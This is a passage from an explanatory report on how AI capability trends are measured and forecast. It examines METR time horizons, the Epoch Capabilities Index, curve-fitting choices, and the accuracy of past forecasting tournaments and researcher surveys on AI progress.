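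In the last step, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. The slope gives the doubling time. Some of the estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the suite to 228 tasks, are:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
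| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the last rows are probably a little high. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

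### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its method resembles the way testing agencies compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

No model has to take every test. Suppose an old model and a middle one both took test 1, and the middle one and a new one both took test 2. If the middle model leads the old one by 2 units and the new model leads the middle one by 3, the new model leads the old one by 5, even though those two never took the same test. Capability on this index has no upper limit and already works like a logit, so forecasters can extend a straight line without transforming the data.

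Epoch AI reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on November 11, 2026, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out days later and roughly tied Fable 5.2. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a five-point gain takes about four months.

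A high test score does not guarantee good work outside the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Few points, and a record that can only rise

*Time Horizon 1.1* gave new estimates for 14 models, 11 of which were at the frontier when released. The series gains a point only when a company releases a model and METR measures it, and releases come at irregular intervals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate. A flat stretch in the series can therefore mean that nobody measured the new models.

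A running maximum also tends to pick out overestimates. Suppose four equally capable models each have a measured horizon with a standard error of half a doubling, roughly what an interval of a factor of two in either direction implies. The highest measurement will typically be about 40% above the true value. The next record has to beat that inflated number, so the series jumps too far and stays level too long. In practice the bias is smaller, because METR tests all models on the same tasks and many errors affect them equally.

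### Noise in the length of tasks

METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the 2026 suite that take people eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. METR (2026) found that 80% of individual people's times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which pushes up the time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

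The best model is also the most sensitive to choices in the analysis, because few tasks are hard enough to show its limits. METR tried several on Opus 4.6:

- Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut its horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the model had done very well on five public research-engineering tasks.
- Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success cut it from 12 hours to 9. Better results lowered the estimate because failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task.
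- Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

*How to game the METR plot* had already warned that a model's time horizon could rise if it got a few eight-hour tasks right through luck or overfitting.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the slope on a log scale stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating the human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that differs between short and long tasks would change the slope. This could happen if METR's fastest people attempted the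 hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

Changing the tasks matters more. When METR expanded its suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131 without any new models. Revisions to economic data cause the same problem. A forecaster who relied on the old figures would have extrapolated a slower trend than METR now reports.

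### Tests that run out

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026), Timothy Lee wrote that the best-known chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

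METR published an updated time horizon plot on November 20, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that requires judgment, and METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

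Anyone who forecasts METR's figure for next year is therefore also forecasting which tasks METR will use by then.

### Baselines and scales

If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a no-change forecast of it is too low by a factor of 1.2 after one month, 2.8 after six months and 8 after a year. At the recent pace, a no-change forecast of the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 7 points too low after six months. As with the mpox totals, a crowd can beat this baseline just by knowing that the series is rising. The exception is a horizon of a few weeks, over which the record often stays level.

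Trend extrapolation is a better test of crowd forecasts. The 95% interval for the doubling time of METR's time horizon since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Over six months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3, with a central estimate of 2.6. This range is narrower than the measurement error for a single model, so over periods this short a crowd has little room to improve on the fitted trend unless it knows about particular releases or the trend is about to change. Over two years, the same interval gives growth by a factor of 23 to 113.

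The log scale also matters for fitting and scoring. If a curve gives every model half its true horizon, the squared error in METR's original data is about 7 for GPT-4 (horizon 5.4 minutes) and about 7,500 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes). A curve fitted in minutes, like the mpox growth curves fitted to raw counts, therefore mostly follows the latest points.

There is no scale that settles how fast AI is "really" improving. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has steps of equal size, as degrees on a thermometer do. For example, Fithian found that in METR's data, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the scale measured how hard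 tasks are for AI instead, the same models would show a different pattern of speeding up and slowing down.

### Evidence that the pace has changed

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time for recent years are shorter.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
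|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Expanded tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Expanded tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth is faster when measured from a later starting point, which suggests acceleration, but each later start also leaves fewer models. Fithian's result may also explain part of the faster growth, because the frontier crossed the range where gains come easily as it rose from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to an hour in February 2025. It cannot explain all of it, because the horizon then rose from one hour to at least 16 hours by May 2026. Those four doublings took at most 15 months, or less than four months each on average.

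A change in doubling time takes a long time to confirm. If a new record appears every two months, each with a standard error of half a doubling, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises the expected gain between records by only 0.43 standard errors. A forecaster would need at least six new records, or about a year, to have a 90% chance of detecting the change.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, and it links the change to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. The gains are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. This makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This may be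 because models take that test without external tools, but the test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most breaks in the trend.

*METR Time Horizons*, written after the 2026 expansion, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so much faster than everything else.

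So far the evidence from 2026 points the other way. After eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, METR staff estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

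The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. That figure is more relevant to a frontier series, since any company can set the record. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR thinks AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

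dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with other trend lines. A one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the same points quite well. METR argues against a jump alone. The line in METR's chart rises by 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The choice of trend matters even at short horizons, because over six months, continuing at 29 adds 14.5 points, while returning to 15 adds 7.5.

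All these series measure performance on tasks with checkable answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal research work. Naam converts Epoch index scores into METR's units and gets an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The record is too short to establish a trend, but it shows that forecasting a benchmark series is different from forecasting AI's usefulness in ordinary work.

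### Curves that fit equally well

An exponential trend is a modeling choice that METR's data barely constrain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis, refits the expanded data with a model that gives each task its own difficulty, since tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. It then fits four different curves for how ability grows over time. The curves had very close Brier scores and very close scores for predicting held-out data. The table shows when each curve reaches 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals.

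| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (constant doubling time) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic (growth speeds up) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law (growth can speed up or slow down) | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
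| Saturating (growth levels off) | almost never | almost never |

The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate. At that rate, the 10.5 doublings between one month and 125 years take almost four years. On the quadratic curve they take about two years, an average of 2.4 months per doubling. The three growing curves differ by ten months on when they reach one month and by two and a half years on when they reach 125 years. The intervals are too narrow because the analyst treated the human times as exact.

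A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a power law slightly steeper than exponential would fit the whole period well. The analyst then added the older AI models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, but the data now had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits easily. A curve with a break around 2024 might fit better, though the analyst did not fit one.

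The post's second claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, was less well supported. The analyst had assumed that METR calculates success on a task of average difficulty for its length, but withdrew that description after the METR researcher pointed out that the fitted curve already includes both easy and hard tasks at each length. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the analyst's two definitions gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen one. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the analyst's model treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

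### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the data support a coming plateau just as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 frontier models released up to November 2025 and put its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at June 6, 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured both errors in minutes, which favors a curve that fits the last few models, while METR had fitted its exponential on a logarithmic scale. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

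This kind of S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. In the paper's data, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 138 minutes, so the fitted ceiling was around three to five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the month the paper came out, and the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. METR's reason for not fitting S-curves turned out to be sound. An S-curve looks like an exponential until growth slows, so small differences in the early data produce very different ceilings.

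Ge and colleagues' main model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning ability that companies began adding in 2024. They prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. They estimate that the language-model curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

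Growth in AI capabilities hasn't flattened so far. Based on tests and information it had by September 23, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. The November update found continued exponential growth on some capabilities, and METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest that growth is speeding up.

Ge and colleagues wrote that their model was an alternative to exponential growth, not a rigorous forecast, and that progress would continue if another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrived. The model can therefore accommodate any amount of growth by adding a third S-curve. A forecaster using it has to judge when the next breakthrough will come and how large it will be, and past scores contain almost no information about either.

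## Forecasts of AI progress made two or more years ahead

People have forecast AI progress several years ahead in organized projects since at least 2016, and the target dates of many of those forecasts have now passed. Most of these forecasts underestimated AI's test scores. Only one of the projects, a tournament held in 2022, compared people's accuracy with that of simple formulas.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

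Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the format. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed groups, and could revise their forecasts throughout. The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030.

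By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and in September 2025 the institute published the scores. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compares participants with two simple rules: forecasting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

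Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

#### The AI questions

At least four of the 38 questions were about AI. Three asked for the best score on a benchmark: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. This happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

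| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the Brier score would be 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so the errors are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Most members of each group leaned the same way, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove a shared bias.

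#### Why the rules did well overall

The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued.

For example, plants that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Unless capture shrank after 2022, a no-change forecast was at most 0.01 million tonnes too low. Participants were also too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

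AI benchmark scores changed quickly, so a rule that did well on the other questions could still fail on these. The institute's summary reports only each rule's combined score on all 38 questions, but the record on MATH suggests how the rules would have done on the AI questions.

The best MATH score was about 7% until June 30, 2022, when Google announced Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, which scored 50.3%. Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021) resolved at 94.8%, so a no-change forecast made after Minerva was 44.5 points too low. The AI experts in the tournament had a median forecast of 80% for 2024 (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*), which was 14.8 points too low, a relative score of 0.33.

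The trend rule's forecast depends almost entirely on whether its data include Minerva. Without it, the trend was flat at about 7%. With it, a straight line through the August 2021 and June 2022 scores would have passed 100% by mid-2023, and a line on the logit scale would have given more than 99.9% by the end of 2024. With the straight line capped at 100%, both forecasts would have been closer than the experts'. However, two points are a poor basis for a trend, and few forecasters would have trusted the result.

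The superforecasters adjusted slowly to the jump. In their first round of forecasts, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt suggests some may have run out of time. At least one participant later cited the failure of an earlier set of MATH forecasts as a reason not to underestimate progress again.

#### Spending and algorithms

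Participants also expected slow growth in what drives AI progress. Hadshar compares their forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
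| Spending on the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |

Over six years, spending would grow 6 to 49 times under Epoch AI's range of growth rates, but less than 2 times at the top of the superforecasters' range. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was also below Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. Their forecasts look like an extreme case of trend damping. The ranges in the table are not strictly comparable, since Epoch AI's are 80% intervals and the tournament's are 90% intervals.

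### The Hypermind benchmark forecasts of 2021

The MATH forecasts that this participant cited came from a contest Steinhardt had commissioned in 2021 on Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, which Steinhardt's research group had created, was new, so forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate. The best score at the time was 6.9%.

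| Date | Crowd's forecast | Best score | Crowd's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points | 43 points |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 49 points | 63 points |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least 43 points | at least 88 points |

The crowd beat the no-change forecast at all three dates, and its relative score fell from 0.87 to about 0.5. This pattern is expected when a series has strong drift and the crowd recognizes only part of it. The crowd expected the odds of a correct answer to double every year, but they grew about fivefold a year between August 2021 and the end of 2024.

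The result in the first row depends on a coincidence, because Google announced Minerva on the day the 2022 question came due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, so the no-change forecast would have been nearly perfect and the crowd about 6 points too high. When the best score moves in jumps, the result of a comparison can reverse in a day, so a single date is weak evidence of which method is better. The later rows are more reliable, because by then the record had moved far beyond both forecasts.

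The crowd's forecasts for June 2022 were also too low on MMLU (57.1% forecast, 67.5% actual) and slightly too low on a video-recognition test (73.0% forecast, 75.3% actual). They were too high on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures (70.4% forecast, 66.6% actual). The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges.

Some of this was probably due to the contest's design. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark for 60 to 70 people over four years, or about $80 each. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score from a group with a good forecasting record, whose software had no such limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

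### The Metaculus AI tournament

In 2019, the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

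The forecasts showed no bias on average because the crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and paper counts. Its forecasts for the economic indicators were also slightly too high, but by an amount that chance could explain. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations, so those questions are weak evidence about the computing power available for AI. Prieto also suspects that the number of papers published in six months depends more on conference deadlines than on growth in research.

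Prieto scored each forecast as it stood when its question closed, using the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the outcome. Metaculus scales this log score so that a uniform distribution over the allowed range scores 0, and higher is better. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat the uniform distribution, which is a very weak baseline because it ignores even the current value of the series. The study did not compare the crowd with a no-change forecast or a trend.

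Prieto found no detectable change in accuracy with the horizon, measured from a question's closing date to its outcome, but this result may not rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for the effect of each extra unit of horizon was −0.002 to 0.002. If the unit was a day, the score could still change by as much as 0.7 over a year, which is as large as the average score. Prieto describes the comparison as between horizons of under a year and about two years. Questions with horizons of more than six years could not yet have come due.

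The number of forecasters made no detectable difference either. Most questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters, probably enough that averaging in more would not have helped. In an earlier, smaller series of Metaculus questions on AI, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. The questions were different, so this does not show that those forecasters were better.

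### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey of researchers is also a crowd forecast, although respondents answer once, usually without prizes, and never see one another's answers. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, according to its *FAQ* on the method.

#### The 2016 survey

The 2016 survey asked researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. For each milestone, they gave the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers six and a half years later, allowing a year for someone to carry out a task after it became feasible. By Levermore's count, AI had met 10 of the milestones, and the researchers had expected about nine.

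The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Dates 1.2 times later would have scored 0.25 and dates 1.2 times sooner 0.24, so the researchers had the overall pace about right. They were worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which matches the nine expected successes out of 32, would have scored 0.22. Levermore rounded the researchers' probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated, and estimates that the scoring method made their result 5 to 10% worse, so their true lead over the uniform forecast was a little larger. AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

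Levermore judged many milestones subjectively and put the number met at 7 to 15. The forecasts also depend on the wording of the survey question. People asked when human-level AI would have an even chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for the probability that it would arrive within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

The researchers expected the mathematical milestones to take longest. They gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, within 35 years, and of producing theorems worthy of the best journals within 50 years. In 2023, Levermore counted neither as met, and neither seemed overdue. The researchers had given AI a 10% chance of producing such theorems within ten years, or by 2026.

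#### The later surveys

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered another survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. ChatGPT had come out since the previous survey, fourteen months earlier. AI Impacts reports that the expected time until human-level performance fell by one to five decades between the two surveys, depending on the question. If the 2022 forecasts had been right, it would have fallen by only about fourteen months.

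The 2022 survey's forecasts for shorter-term milestones also did badly. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's analysis, pointed out that the 2022 respondents had put several milestones about five years away, but ChatGPT met them within months. The reader concluded that the 2016 group's good score might have been luck, and 32 tasks over one period are too few to rule that out.

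In the most striking miss, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem 21 months later, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

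Other forecasters did better but were still far off. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. That question is stricter, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in 2025 that very capable AI could arrive by 2030, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

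No simple rule could have forecast this event directly, because a first solution has no past values. A no-change rule would have predicted that it would never happen. A forecaster could have extrapolated scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, on which AI reached 94% by September 2026, but would still have had to decide what score goes with solving an open problem. Todd had expected a wider gap between doing well on the benchmark and solving an open problem, so even a perfect forecast of the benchmark would not have been enough to predict the event.

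### Forecasts that have not come due

The unresolved questions from the 2022 tournament include whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters estimated a 1% chance and experts 9%. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks up to 2100, so it is little help in deciding whom to believe about the distant future.

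For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours at the start of the survey, so eight hours is 2.4 doublings away. If it doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated for the 50% time horizon since 2023, it will reach eight hours in about ten and a half months, in early March 2027. All three median forecasts are later than that, which implies that growth will slow down.

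## Forecasts of AI progress made up to about eighteen months ahead

A wrong growth rate causes a smaller error over one year than over three. Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 also had more information than those in 2022, including the first results from reasoning models. Even so, most of their forecasts were too low, and the main exception came from a crowd that already expected rapid progress.

### The AI Digest survey

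Between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people responded, and they could skip any question.

Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample of any profession. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

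The table gives the median forecasts. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue times twelve.

| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the change foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
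| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |

The last column shows the change the crowd forecast divided by the change that happened, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and a no-change forecast scores 0. The distance between the crowd's score and 1 is the crowd's error as a fraction of the no-change forecast's error. This fraction ranges from 0.02 for FrontierMath to 0.56 for revenue, so the crowd beat the no-change forecast on all six measures.

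On the five benchmarks, forecasts predicted an average of 90% of the rise in scores. By the same calculation, the Hypermind crowd in 2021 predicted only 22% of the rise in the best MATH score over two years.

The crowd was less accurate than the no-change forecast on a seventh question, about public opinion. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In 2024, about 0.4% named computers or advancing technology. The crowd's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the outcome was about 0.6%. The crowd's error was five to eight times the no-change forecast's, depending on which months of 2024 are used as the starting point.

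#### Starting values that changed during the survey

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The best reported score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 0.60 to 0.61 on RE-Bench. Measured from these new scores, the rise the crowd predicted was 0.96 times the actual rise on FrontierMath and 1.77 times the actual rise on SWE-bench Verified, where the crowd expected 16 points and the outcome was 9. AI Digest did not accept the 71.7% because OpenAI had counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts worked.

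Two other starting values were already out of date. AI Digest gave respondents a Cybench score of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the companies' total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. With these corrections, the crowd predicted 0.46 of the change in the Cybench score and 0.40 of the change in revenue.

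The combined median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but it makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The median was about 30 points too low among forecasts made before o3 and about 10 points too high among those made afterward, and these errors canceled. A different mix of early and late forecasts would have changed the combined median.

Changes to the tests also affected the outcomes. The RE-Bench result covers five of its seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, though Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised it to 72.6%, which lowered the crowd's share from 0.85 to 0.74.

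#### Why Cybench was too low and SWE-bench too high

Among respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, several didn't extrapolate the existing trend and said only that the tasks were hard. Many also wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

Respondents argued that companies were training hard for SWE-bench Verified and that benchmark scores often rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and says it can't fully explain the shortfall. Faulty questions probably affect only 5 to 10% of the test.

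People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the second group's slight advantage was not statistically significant.

#### Ranges and probabilities

Respondents could also give an 80% range. The share of ranges that contained the outcome was 70% to 87% for the five benchmarks, depending on the benchmark, 58% for revenue and 73% for public opinion. The average across all seven questions was 77%. The ranges were much better calibrated than the narrow ones people usually give, but only 111 to 149 people gave usable ranges on each question, and all of them were judged against the same single outcome.

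AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time but much better than the 1 from predicting no change with certainty.

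### Would a trend line have done better?

Neither AI Digest nor Epoch AI published a trend forecast to compare with the crowd's. For revenue, the past figures that AI Digest lists with the question are enough to calculate one.

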